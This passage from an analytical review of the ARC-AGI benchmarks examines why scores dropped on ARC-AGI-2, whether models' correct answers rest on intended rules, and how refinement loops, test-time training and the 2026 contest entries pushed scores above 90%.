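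The effect on other systems depends on how many of the puzzles they solved had also been solved by the 2020 programs. If the ARChitects' system had solved 56 of the 100 puzzles, including all 49 that were deleted, it would have solved seven of the remaining 51, or 14%. With less overlap, it would have scored higher. So deletion could account for much of its fall, but not for a score as low as 2.5%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 8% for o3. These figures are illustrative, because the 49 puzzles came from the private set and the later scores from the semi-private one.

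The designers may have selected further against AI systems. The description of the podcast episode *ARC Prize v2 Launch! (Francois Chollet and Mike Knoop)* (2025) says that the puzzles were "adversarially selected" so that leading reasoning models could not solve them. *Data Understanding* disagrees, arguing that the designers could have made o3 score zero but chose not to. Chollet and colleagues mention "existing AI testing" as part of matching the evaluation sets, but that does not mean they rejected puzzles because a model had solved them.

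ARC Prize's estimate for the o3 preview gives some support for further selection. It used ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that the designers had carried over to ARC-AGI-2. The preview had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at its lower setting, so deleting 49 puzzles would have left it with at least 52% on the rest. If it solved only about 4% of the carried-over puzzles, they must have been unusually hard for it. Nobody had rewritten these puzzles to add steps, so selection alone would explain the low score. But ARC Prize does not say how many puzzles were carried over or how it turned the results into an estimate, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

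ARC Prize lists an average human score of 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2, a far smaller drop than the AI systems', which suggests that the new puzzles were not simply harder for everyone. The two groups of people are not directly comparable, because the first were online workers and the second attended in person and earned money for each solution. Chollet and colleagues also acknowledge that the new puzzles take more thought, whereas people could often solve the old ones almost instantly.

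The designers also kept puzzles that at least two people had solved and removed puzzles that programs had solved. This selection alone would have widened the gap between people and machines. It is reasonable if the aim is to find tasks that people can do and AI systems can't, but it means the size of the gap depends partly on the selection, not only on how well people and machines reason.

### Was the cause greater depth?

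Vahdati and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to compositional depth. They state that the average number of steps rose from 1.3 in ARC-AGI-1 to 2.7 in ARC-AGI-2 and call this "the only systematic difference" between the two. They therefore conclude that the ability to combine rules is the factor that limits current systems.

Their survey gives no source for the two averages and does not specify which puzzles they cover, who counted the steps or what counts as a step. The last omission matters most, because the number of steps depends on which functions the language has. An average given to one decimal place means little unless those functions are fixed. For example, puzzle 898e7135 takes three steps if the language has separate functions for cropping, resizing objects and fitting them into holes, but two if a single function does both the resizing and the fitting.

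The new puzzles have larger grids, more objects and more concepts, and the designers discarded puzzles that programs had solved, so the claim that only depth changed is also wrong. Vahdati and colleagues themselves list symbols and context-dependent rules among the changes. A puzzle with a key might need only three steps, yet a program that has no way to look up a colour in the key could not solve it.

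Icecuber searched chains of up to four functions, so the average puzzle, at 2.7 steps, should have been within its limit if each step had matched one of its functions. Since icecuber solved under 2% of the puzzles, the extra depth cannot fully explain its low score. It probably lacked many of the operations it needed, or had no way to express conditions and loops.

The other systems' scores can be tested with the compounding-error formula used for word problems. The test assumes that a system has the same chance of getting each step right on both benchmarks and that every puzzle has the average number of steps. A score of 53% on puzzles with 1.3 steps then implies a 61% chance per step, which would give a score of 27% on puzzles with 2.7 steps.

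| System | ARC-AGI-1 score | ARC-AGI-2 score expected from depth | Actual ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARChitects | 56.0% | 30% | 2.5% |
| o3 (medium) | 53.0% | 27% | 3.0% |
| o4-mini (medium) | 41.8% | 16% | 2.4% |
| o3-mini (high) | 34.5% | 11% | 3.0% |
| Icecuber | 17.0% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

The systems that did best on ARC-AGI-1 scored about a tenth of what the calculation predicts. The calculation is crude, since real puzzles vary in depth and steps vary in difficulty. But if the survey's averages are right, a gap this large suggests that either each step became much harder or other changes also lowered the scores. Only Icecuber came close to its expected score, but this may be a coincidence, because the designers had removed the kind of puzzle it could solve.

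Vahdati and colleagues also argue that scores fell by a similar factor for all types of system, usually two and a half to three, and so the systems must share the same weakness. That range partly reflects stronger models released after May 2025. In the May results, scores fell by between about 11-fold for icecuber and 26-fold for o1-pro. Because the systems solved so few puzzles, one more success could change these ratios considerably.

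Greater depth probably contributed to the fall in scores, because systems could solve puzzles with a few simple rules but failed when the rules interacted. To measure how much, researchers would need sets of puzzles that differ only in the number of steps, with the same grid sizes, numbers of objects and primitives. GSM-∞ allowed a similar comparison for word problems by generating questions with a chosen number of operations. ARC-AGI-2's designers wrote their puzzles by hand and changed many features at once, which made the benchmark harder but also made it hard to tell how much each change lowered scores.

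## 2023 to 2026: checking whether a right answer rests on the right rule

Even on a harder puzzle, a right answer does not show which rule the solver used. In the following one-row puzzle, invented for illustration, the intended rule is to output the middle colour. A surface rule is to find the numbers that occur least often and output the second smallest of them, or the only one if there is just one.

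| | Input | Middle colour | Surface rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 2 2 5 2 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pair 2 | 1 4 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Test A | 3 5 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Test B | 5 3 9 | 3 | 5 |

Both rules fit the demonstration pairs and give the right answer on test A, so only test B distinguishes them. The coincidental fits in program search led to wrong answers, but this one can earn full marks. A partial-input baseline would not detect it either, because both rules use the whole puzzle.

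One remedy is to add test inputs. If each input contains three different colours in random order, the middle one is the second smallest a third of the time. The surface rule then has a 1 in 3 chance of passing one test, a 1 in 27 chance of passing three, and about a 1 in 59,000 chance of passing ten. Another remedy is to ask the solver for its rule.

### Many variations on one concept

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* took the first approach in 2023. It has 160 puzzles with three test inputs each, 480 in all, and the ten puzzles for each concept use it in different ways. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape, and in another it keeps only the lines that point the same way. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in half, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical and only the left one otherwise. A surface rule that works for one of these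 puzzles is unlikely to work for the others, so a solver that gets most of a group right probably grasps the concept.

By that standard, the machines tested in 2023 did badly. Icecuber did best among them, scoring 51%, compared with 91% for people. With the same three guesses per test input, the second-placed program of 2020 averaged 28% and GPT-4 averaged 19%. GPT-4 did best on the concept of finding the centre, where it scored 33%.

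The designers acknowledged that a few puzzles allow shortcuts, such as copying the test input, but thought it highly unlikely that a program could solve most of the puzzles in a group that way. This argument is good against a single shortcut but weaker against a solver that can invent a different surface rule for every puzzle.

### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules directly. They gave the 480 ConceptARC test inputs to three reasoning models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and asked each for the output grid and a rule in plain language. Their study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, was first titled *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*

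The models received the grids either as text, with a digit for each colour, or as images. In some runs they could also write and run Python. The researchers ran o3 at low and medium reasoning effort, and gave the other two models a budget of 16,000 tokens, roughly equivalent to medium effort. The human answers came from the 2023 study, in which people worked from images. All scores count only the first attempt, so the human figure is lower than the 91% above.

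| Solver, medium effort | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | | | 73.0% | |

More reasoning helped with text, where o3 had scored 68.3% at low effort, but it helped with images only when o3 could also use Python. The models often misjudged the size of a grid in an image, and with Python they could partly correct for this by using image-processing software. Some of the failures on text were correct grids in the wrong format, and counting these raises Claude's score from 60.2% to 72.5%.

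The researchers then sorted the rules into three classes by hand. An intended rule expresses the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits the demonstrations in some other way, and a wrong rule does not fit them. Claude gave the surface rule from the miniature puzzle when it answered a real ConceptARC puzzle about the middle colour. Its grid was correct, but the researchers classed the rule as unintended.

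More test inputs would not always catch such a rule. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box (the smallest rectangle that contains it). This rule works for the demonstrations and all the test inputs, although it has nothing to do with depth.

The next table covers the runs at medium effort with Python. The three middle columns sort the correct grids by the rule the model stated for each, leaving out grids the researchers could not classify. The last column gives the share of all 480 test inputs for which the model stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was correct.

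| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Intended rule, all grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 57% |
| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 46% |
| Claude, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 58% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 40% |
| Gemini, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 24% |
| Claude, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 14% |
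| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | unknown |

Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy overstates the models' ability with text and understates it with images. The claim about text holds for o3 and Gemini but not for Claude, which stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced the right grid. The claim about images holds for all three models. Gemini stated the intended rule four times as often as it produced the right grid, so many of its failures came from misreading the image or drawing the answer badly.

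About 27% of o3's correct text grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The researchers could not classify another 19% of the human rules, which were missing or unclear. Excluding these raises the human figure to 9%. If all of them were unintended or wrong, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the unclassified rules make the size of the gap less certain.

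### How far to trust a stated rule

A model may solve a puzzle with one rule and state another. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule would produce the grid that came with it, and it did in 92% to 98% of cases when the puzzles were given as text. This check can detect careless descriptions, but it can't separate two rules that produce the same grid. If a model picks the second-smallest number and then writes "the middle colour", its answer to test A passes the check. Models could therefore be using surface rules more often than they state them.

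The rules also varied from run to run. When the researchers ran 48 of the test inputs three times, the share of each model's rules in each class was stable, but its rule for a given input fell into the same class all three times for only 54% to 56% of the inputs. The shares therefore describe a model's overall tendencies and don't imply that it has a fixed method for each puzzle.

People's explanations are not always reliable either. The original ConceptARC study excluded 55 of its 482 participants for giving empty or nonsensical explanations, such as "Nice". It also collected no rules from people whose grids were wrong, so the last cell of the table is unknown.

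Raters have to judge what a rule's author meant and what the puzzle's designer wanted. Four raters who independently classified 192 rules agreed about 85% of the time, which is enough to support a large difference between people and models but is weaker support for small differences between models. The standard also depends on human preferences, because an unintended rule fits everything the solver has seen. *ARCANA* (2026), another set of grid puzzles, settles such cases by choosing the rule that is most natural to people, so a solver that reasons well but not as people do can still fail.

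Another weakness of the comparison is that the models saw digits while the people saw colours. Digits can lead a solver to rules about size and order, and people might use such rules too if they saw digits. Beger and colleagues concede that nobody has tested this, but reply that the claims of humanlike abstraction were based on scores obtained with digits. The encoding is probably not the whole explanation, because o3 also gave unintended rules for about a fifth of its correct grids when it was given images, although it could use Python to turn those images into numbers.

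In a further experiment, which did not rely on stated rules, the researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". This leaves every puzzle's intended rule unchanged. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2 fell from 79% to 65% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on those of ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suspect that the model had overfitted to the digits through training on ARC. The drop is consistent with that explanation, but unfamiliar symbols could also make grids harder to read for a model that uses no numerical shortcuts.

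### Human and machine errors

Wrong answers can be more informative than right ones, because different rules usually produce different mistakes. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) collected answers from 1,729 people to the 800 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and compared their mistakes with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Greenblatt's GPT-4o system. People chose the wrong grid size in roughly 30% of their wrong answers, compared with about 10% for Claude and 8% for Greenblatt's system. People also copied an example or the test input more often. But they gained more from a second attempt, which raised their score on the evaluation puzzles from 47.8% to 60.2%, while Greenblatt's system improved only from 38.5% to 42%.

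When the grid size was right, all three got about 19% of the cells wrong on average, while human and machine errors differed in about 25% of cells. LeGris and colleagues took this as clear evidence that the errors differed in kind. But they did not report how much two people's errors differ, so the 25% has no baseline.

Different people often make the same mistake. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 puzzles to 260 people and found that many of the wrong grids were identical, even when people had reached them in different ways.

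*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* tried to recover the rules behind the human errors in H-ARC and compare them with the rules behind the errors of two newer models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. For each wrong grid, a language model proposed small edits to a correct program, and the researchers kept the edited programs that produced the same wrong grid. The method reproduced 49% of the human errors and 51% to 63% of the models' errors, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

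The most common type of error, for both people and models, was to apply the right operation but use the wrong feature to choose its target or setting. In one puzzle, the solver must colour the odd shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong human answer matches the output of a program that picks the rightmost shape, a rule that works for the first two demonstration pairs but not the third.

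Rules that fit every demonstration pair but failed on the test accounted for 1.7% of the reproduced human errors and 6.7% of Qwen's.

The models' errors more often involved extra arithmetic, such as doubling a number, while people more often left out a drawing or colouring step. People and models also struggled with different puzzles. The correlation between their success rates was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model configurations.

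This method has a weakness similar to that of stated rules, because a program that reproduces an answer may not be the one the solver used. The method also cannot add lines to the correct program, so it probably misses errors from overcomplicated rules, which Beger and colleagues found that models sometimes state.

### Tests of newer models

*PotARCin* replaced human raters with programs that check five uses of a rule. After seeing the demonstration pairs, the model has to do each of these in a separate conversation:

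1. Write a program that applies the rule.
2. Judge whether each of five new pairs follows it.
3. Make a new pair that follows it.
4. Repair a pair that breaks it.
5. Work back from an output to a possible input.

On the 400 public training puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got 84% to 89% of the output grids right, MiniMax M2.5 got 73% and Kimi K2.5 got 63%. The models passed all five tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Kimi had the lowest grid score but passed all five tasks nearly twice as often as MiniMax. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tasks on more than 8%.

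Compounding errors explain part of the drop, as they do in long word problems. The study also has no human scores for the five tasks, so it can't show that people would do better. It mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort, so they may not have been at their best.

*PotARCin* also finds that a model can write a correct program for a rule and still misapply the rule in another task. It reports that models "frequently contradict their own formalized rule". On the public puzzles, when a model's program was correct but its answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed 21% of the time. Low agreement is close to guaranteed in these cases, because a wrong answer must normally conflict with a correct program.

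Repeated testing gives stronger evidence of unreliability. The researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks and tested it ten more times on each, mostly with new grids. It failed at least once on 15 of the 20.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test inputs, around the original 16 concepts. Qwen3.5-27B, the best openly available model they tested, solved at least one input in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. A surface rule that works on only some inputs would produce this pattern, but so would errors in applying the right rule. A solver that knows the rule but has a 10% chance of error on each grid would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

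An experiment with VARC, the small network that treats ARC as an image problem, suggests that too few examples are part of the cause. When trained on three demonstration pairs per puzzle, VARC solved all ten inputs in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 pairs, which rule out more of the surface rules that fit by coincidence, it solved all ten in 58%. That was more than any of the language models, though they had seen only three pairs.

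Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity, which does not depend on the models' self-reports. In Qwen3.5-27B, the internal representations of two puzzles that share an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, were closer together than those of two puzzles that do not in up to 73% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. At the layer where this figure peaked, the result for puzzles that share a concept, such as inside and outside, was 64.5%. The model evidently represents something more general than individual puzzles, though its categories are closer to a list of transformation types than to the concepts the puzzle designers intended. The researchers have not yet altered these representations to test whether the model uses them to answer.

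## 2025 to 2026: how ARC-AGI-2 was solved

In May 2025, the best scores on ARC-AGI-2 were about 3%. According to Faisal, ARC Prize announced on 4 December 2026 that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had won that year's contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles. By then, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had passed 90% on the semi-private puzzles, where people average roughly two thirds.

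The table shows the main steps. Some cost cells are empty because ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives the dates of the later models' scores, does not list costs.

| Date | System | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | Semi-private | 3.0% | |
| Late 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | Private | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
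| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | Semi-private | 54% | $31 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (high) | Semi-private | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Semi-private | 92.5% | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Semi-private | 95.8% | |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | Private | 91.25% | at most about $0.42 |

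### Refinement loops

A refinement loop proposes a solution to one puzzle, checks it and revises it, usually many times. Greenblatt's 2024 system had a single round of revision. Chollet and colleagues call these loops the defining theme of 2025. Their definition also includes test-time training, because it repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to fit the demonstrations, so it covers nearly every method that did well that year. The loops described here all revise a written rule.

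The company Poetiq built the most successful one. According to The Decoder, it gets an existing language model to do most of the work:

1. The model writes a program for the puzzle.
2. The system runs the program and checks whether its output is correct.
3. If there are errors, the model fixes the program, and the system checks it again.
4. The system combines the results of several independent runs.

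Suppose the rule is that objects of colour 3 slide left and objects of colour 5 slide right. The model's first program might slide everything left. When that program fails on a demonstration with a colour 5 object, the model can use the correct output, where the object moved right, to add an "if" to the program. A brute-force search would discard the failed program and try the next one on its list.

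ARC Prize (2025) verified that the loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% at $0.81 per puzzle to 54% at $31 per puzzle. At those rates, the model alone would solve 31 of 100 puzzles for $81, or about $2.60 per solution. With the loop, it would solve 54 for $3,100, so each of the 23 extra solutions would cost about $131. Poetiq reported a similar gain for Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle.

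These figures don't show how much of the gain came from revising programs. A budget 38 times as large could also fund many fresh attempts, and the analysis doesn't include a run of Gemini 3 Pro with the same budget used only for fresh attempts. Revision probably helped, since Greenblatt had found it a much better use of computation than generating more first drafts.

In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman describes a loop that develops rules as plain English instructions instead of programs. An earlier version used Python, which a computer can run and score exactly, but Berman found many ARC-AGI-2 rules too complex to write as tidy code. In the new version, a second model follows the instructions on the demonstration inputs, and the loop further develops the ones that work best. However, a correct instruction can fail if the second model makes a mistake in following it.

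*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists ARC-AGI-2 scores of 29.4% for Berman's loop with the model Grok 4 and 26.0% for Pang's loop, which writes Python and builds a library of reusable functions as it goes. Poetiq's loop also writes Python and scored far higher than either, although with a newer model, so Python was evidently less of an obstacle than Berman thought.

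A loop also needs good first guesses. Checking can identify a wrong program, but if the model's guesses are nowhere near the rule, it has nothing useful to revise. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes how two people worked for three months on generating Python programs for ARC-AGI-2 and scored 1.67% on the semi-private set, which is two puzzles out of 120.

The observer quoted by The Decoder objected that Poetiq's approach was specific to ARC and might not work on practical problems. Poetiq replied that the solver is specialised but the system behind it is designed for general use. ARC Prize also calls the existing loops domain-specific, but argues that the general method works where the model knows enough about the subject and its answers can be checked. ARC's demonstration pairs make this checking unusually easy and exact.

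### NVARC and the 2025 contest

Contest entries run offline, so they could not use Gemini or Claude. The 2025 contest attracted 1,455 teams. The winner, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private puzzles, followed by the ARChitects with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%. All three used some form of test-time training or repeated refinement by a neural network, and none relied mainly on searching for programs.

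NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, followed the ARChitects' 2024 design but used a newer language model with four billion parameters and far more practice material. The team published 103,000 synthetic puzzles and 3.2 million altered versions of puzzles. According to Nguyen and Trinh, who used NVARC's model in the 2026 contest, the released version trains on altered copies of a puzzle's demonstrations and then searches for every answer grid above a probability cutoff, as the earlier design did. NVARC's cutoff is 20%. Unlike the earlier design, it trains a separate adapter for each puzzle and ranks the grids by how often the search finds them as well as by how likely they are.

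The ARChitects' 2024 system had scored only 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2. The synthetic puzzles may explain part of the tenfold rise, but NVARC also had a better base model, trained it separately on each puzzle, and added components from the Tiny Recursive Model. The computation at test time was clearly important. When Nguyen and Trinh sampled answers from NVARC's model without test-time training or the search, and had another model choose between them, this scored 10.4% on the semi-private puzzles, compared with an average of 29.0% for the full procedure.

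Nguyen and Trinh also tested whether more synthetic puzzles would help. They continued training NVARC's model on 1,920 records of real ARC puzzles, which raised its average to 31.7%. Six models trained on synthetic puzzles as well, or mostly on them, scored between 26.5% and 29.3%. One of the six was trained on 36,000 puzzles from a single generator. Its accuracy on new puzzles from that generator rose from 5.8% to 61.7%, but its correct answers on 47 real test inputs fell from nine to eight.

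That model learned its generator's transformations very well but did not measurably improve on ARC. Synthetic practice seems to help only when the puzzles are similar enough to the real ones, and Nguyen and Trinh's often weren't. For example, every input in their largest collection had six colours and a colour key along one edge. NVARC's model may also have already learned most of what it could from synthetic puzzles.

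### Models that needed no outside loop

During 2026, commercial models overtook Poetiq's result without any added software. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following semi-private scores for Claude Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-2:

| Reasoning effort | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Medium | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| High | 72.1% | $2.74 |

Even at low effort, the model scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro had with Poetiq's loop, at about a twentieth of the cost. At medium effort, it scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.5 had a few months earlier, at almost the same cost. So the improvement over Opus 4.5 did not come from spending more on each puzzle.

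GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% on 9 July. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 scored 88.3% at high effort and 90.4% at maximum effort, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.8%. The test has 120 puzzles, so these three scores are too close to rank the models.

The companies have not explained which changes produced these gains, but the models probably do more of the refinement themselves. In late 2025, Chollet and colleagues already saw models checking and correcting their work within a chain of thought. Opus 4.5, for example, wrote that it needed to re-examine a solution that might not satisfy all of a puzzle's constraints. The researchers expected companies to build more general versions of the outside loops into their products.

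More reasoning is not always useful. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 to solve the same puzzle.

ARC Prize tested the openly available model Qwen3.8-27B at several reasoning settings. Nguyen and Trinh cite scores on the semi-private test set of 1.5% without reasoning, 22.8% at low effort and 42.4% at the highest effort, which cost $0.45 per puzzle. The model's weights were the same each time, so almost all of its score with reasoning depended on the text it wrote before answering.

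### The 2026 contest

The target for the 2026 contest was 85% on the private puzzles within Kaggle's limits. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* announced that this would be the benchmark's last official contest on Kaggle. As in 2025, a program had 12 hours on four graphics processors to attempt all 240 semi-private and private puzzles. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* puts the computing budget at $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

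Nguyen and Trinh's account of their own entries shows how tight these limits are for a model that reasons at length. On the contest computers, Qwen3.8-27B can write about 490 tokens a second, or 21 million in 12 hours. That allows 62,000 tokens for each of the roughly 340 test inputs, slightly more than the 2024 o3 preview used for a single sample.

At first, Qwen scored 26.8% under these conditions, mainly because it often ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. In one test on public puzzles, only 8% of the answers it gave after being cut off were right. Nguyen and Trinh trained the model on its own successful reasoning, but most of the improvement came from allocating its time better. Their software gave every input one long attempt before giving any input a second. It also had the model write a Python program after each answer and checked the program against the demonstrations.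 This often produced a good second guess.

These changes raised the score to 44.0%, about the same as ARC Prize had measured for the original model without a time limit. The team then switched to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which contains many small networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. They removed the experts that mattered least, which freed enough memory to work on more puzzles at once. With a tool for checking programs, this model scored 56.7% on the semi-private set, more than twice the winning score of 2025, though that score was on the private set.

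Chen's 91.25% was much higher still. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs came second, that four teams passed 85%, and that all the winning programs are open source and can run offline. He attributes the year's overall progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation". Neither his article nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's method, so it is unclear how much of the score came from search, from training on similar puzzles, or from a better underlying model.

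On ARC Prize's leaderboard of commercial and open models, every model that scored above 91.25% on the semi-private puzzles came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and an offline program cannot call their services. The best model from any other company, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7%. Unless Chen had access to a stronger model that is not listed, the entry must have added something substantial, such as specialised training or a better way of finding and checking rules.

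Faisal mentions a much smaller model, with 76 million parameters and trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. NVARC's language model is about 50 times as large and averaged 29% in Nguyen and Trinh's runs. Evidently, about a third of the puzzles can be solved without general training on text.

### AlexNot and resistance to search

ARC-AGI-2's designers had tried to make brute-force search ineffective, and icecuber's score of 1.6% suggested they had succeeded. But AlexNot, the search program by Case and Danger that uses no neural network, solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles (13.33%), which complicates that conclusion.

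AlexNot searches by evolution, repeatedly altering its most promising programs. It favours programs that are short and leave little of the demonstrations unexplained, on the principle that the best explanation compresses the data most. It uses hand-written pattern-matchers to narrow down which changes to try, rather than trying every operation everywhere. Case and Danger estimate the cost at $0.000035 per puzzle, over 5,000 times less than NVARC's.

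They describe the score as on par with the top three of the 2025 contest. It is slightly higher than MindsAI's 12.64%, but the contest scores come from private puzzles and AlexNot's comes from public ones. Although the designers matched the two sets for human difficulty, developers can still fit a program to the public set. Icecuber scored about twice as high on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 as on the private ones. If AlexNot's score fell by the same proportion, it would be about 7%, still well above icecuber's score on ARC-AGI-2.

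AlexNot has been scored on hidden puzzles only in combination with NVARC's system, and together they reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. AlexNot needs less than five minutes for all 240 puzzles, which leaves nearly all of the 12 hours for the neural network. Case and Danger take the combined score as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together than either does alone.

The evidence for that is weak. NVARC's released system averaged 29.0% in four of Nguyen and Trinh's runs, and adding AlexNot appears to have raised the score by about 2.5 points, to 31.53%. But the 31.53% comes from a single run, and when Nguyen and Trinh repeatedly ran identical versions of NVARC-based systems, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so the gain could be partly luck.

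If AlexNot solved 13% of the hidden puzzles and its successes were independent of NVARC's, it would solve 13% of the 71% that NVARC missed, adding about nine points. The smaller gain suggests that AlexNot solves fewer hidden puzzles than public ones, or mostly the same ones as NVARC. The two-answer limit may also have reduced the gain, because each answer from AlexNot may displace a correct one from NVARC.

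These results narrow the claim that ARC-AGI-2 resists search, but they don't overturn it. The puzzles resist a search through short chains of the operations that worked in 2020. They are less resistant when hand-written pattern-matchers direct the search, as in AlexNot, or when a language model does, as in Poetiq's loop. Scores could not have risen from 3% to 54% by generating and testing programs if the puzzles resisted every kind of search.

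Many systems now combine search and learning. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that can spend up to 60% of its 12 hours having a language model write candidate programs, which a genetic search then alters and recombines. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) notes that competitive solvers increasingly mix synthetic data, adaptation, search and ensembles. It is therefore hard to say whether such a system's score came from search or from learning.

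### Gemini 3 and the colour code

In its review of 2025, ARC Prize argued that models were overfitting to ARC, and that keeping test puzzles private cannot prevent this kind of overfitting if they closely resemble the public ones. Chollet and colleagues call this knowledge overfitting. ARC Prize believed this was happening on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but could not tell whether companies were doing it deliberately.

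Its evidence came from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt showed the grids as digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Those are the colours ARC's puzzle viewer uses for 3 and 6.

The code is an arbitrary convention, so the model could not have worked it out from the puzzle. Picking two different colours at random from the right ten would have given it a 1 in 90 chance of matching both digits. It almost certainly saw ARC material in training and recognised the format. That is unsurprising, since the public puzzles are online, along with solutions and many articles about them.

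A model can recognise the format without benefiting from it. It could learn the colour code from a single web page, and knowing the code would not help it find a puzzle's rule, since falling objects fall the same way whether 3 means green or purple. Or the model may have practised on thousands of similar puzzles and learned which transformations to expect. It could have made the remark about green and magenta in either case, and the remark is not evidence that it had seen any of the hidden puzzles. ARC Prize acknowledged that it was "not precisely sure how much" exposure was helping.

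A proper measurement would compare two models that differ only in whether their training included ARC material, and companies have not published such a comparison for their leading models. Nguyen and Trinh's experiments come closest, on a small scale. More training on real ARC puzzles raised the average score of NVARC's model by 2.8 points, but the model had already been trained on many ARC-style puzzles, so the figure excludes any gain from those.

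They also trained Qwen3.8-27B to answer without reasoning, using about 37,000 examples, most of them synthetic. It scored 2.1% on the semi-private puzzles, while the original model scored 1.5% without reasoning and 42.4% with it. This training did not replace reasoning. However, Qwen's original training may have included ARC puzzles, which the model could draw on while reasoning.

When Beger and colleagues replaced the usual digits with unfamiliar symbols, GPT-5.2 lost about a third of its score on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so exposure may have played a larger role. That figure probably overstates how much familiarity with the digits helped, since the new symbols may also have been harder to read. But the experiment doesn't measure any benefit from knowing the usual transformations, because those stayed the same.

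### Exploit or growing ability

The conditions of the 2026 contest rule out some of the less flattering explanations for a high score. Chen's program could not have memorised the private answers unless they had leaked, and contestants could not tune their entries to those puzzles as they had in 2020. The commercial models' semi-private scores are slightly weaker evidence, but leaked answers are a less likely explanation for scores above 90% because at least one system scored that high on the private puzzles without them.

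The limit on computing also rules out the most expensive kind of sampling. Chen had about 42 cents per puzzle, compared with $31 for Poetiq's loop and thousands of dollars for the o3 preview at its higher setting. The limit restricts a search on ordinary processors much less. A program that tests 10,000 candidates a second could try 1.8 million in the three minutes available per puzzle, about half of the three-step chains that 150 primitives can form. So a low price alone does not prove that an entry found its rules with few guesses.

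Secrecy and the computing limit don't restrict what developers do before the contest run. For example, NVARC's reported cost of $0.20 per puzzle doesn't include its training on millions of puzzles. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, such preparation makes the scores less impressive.

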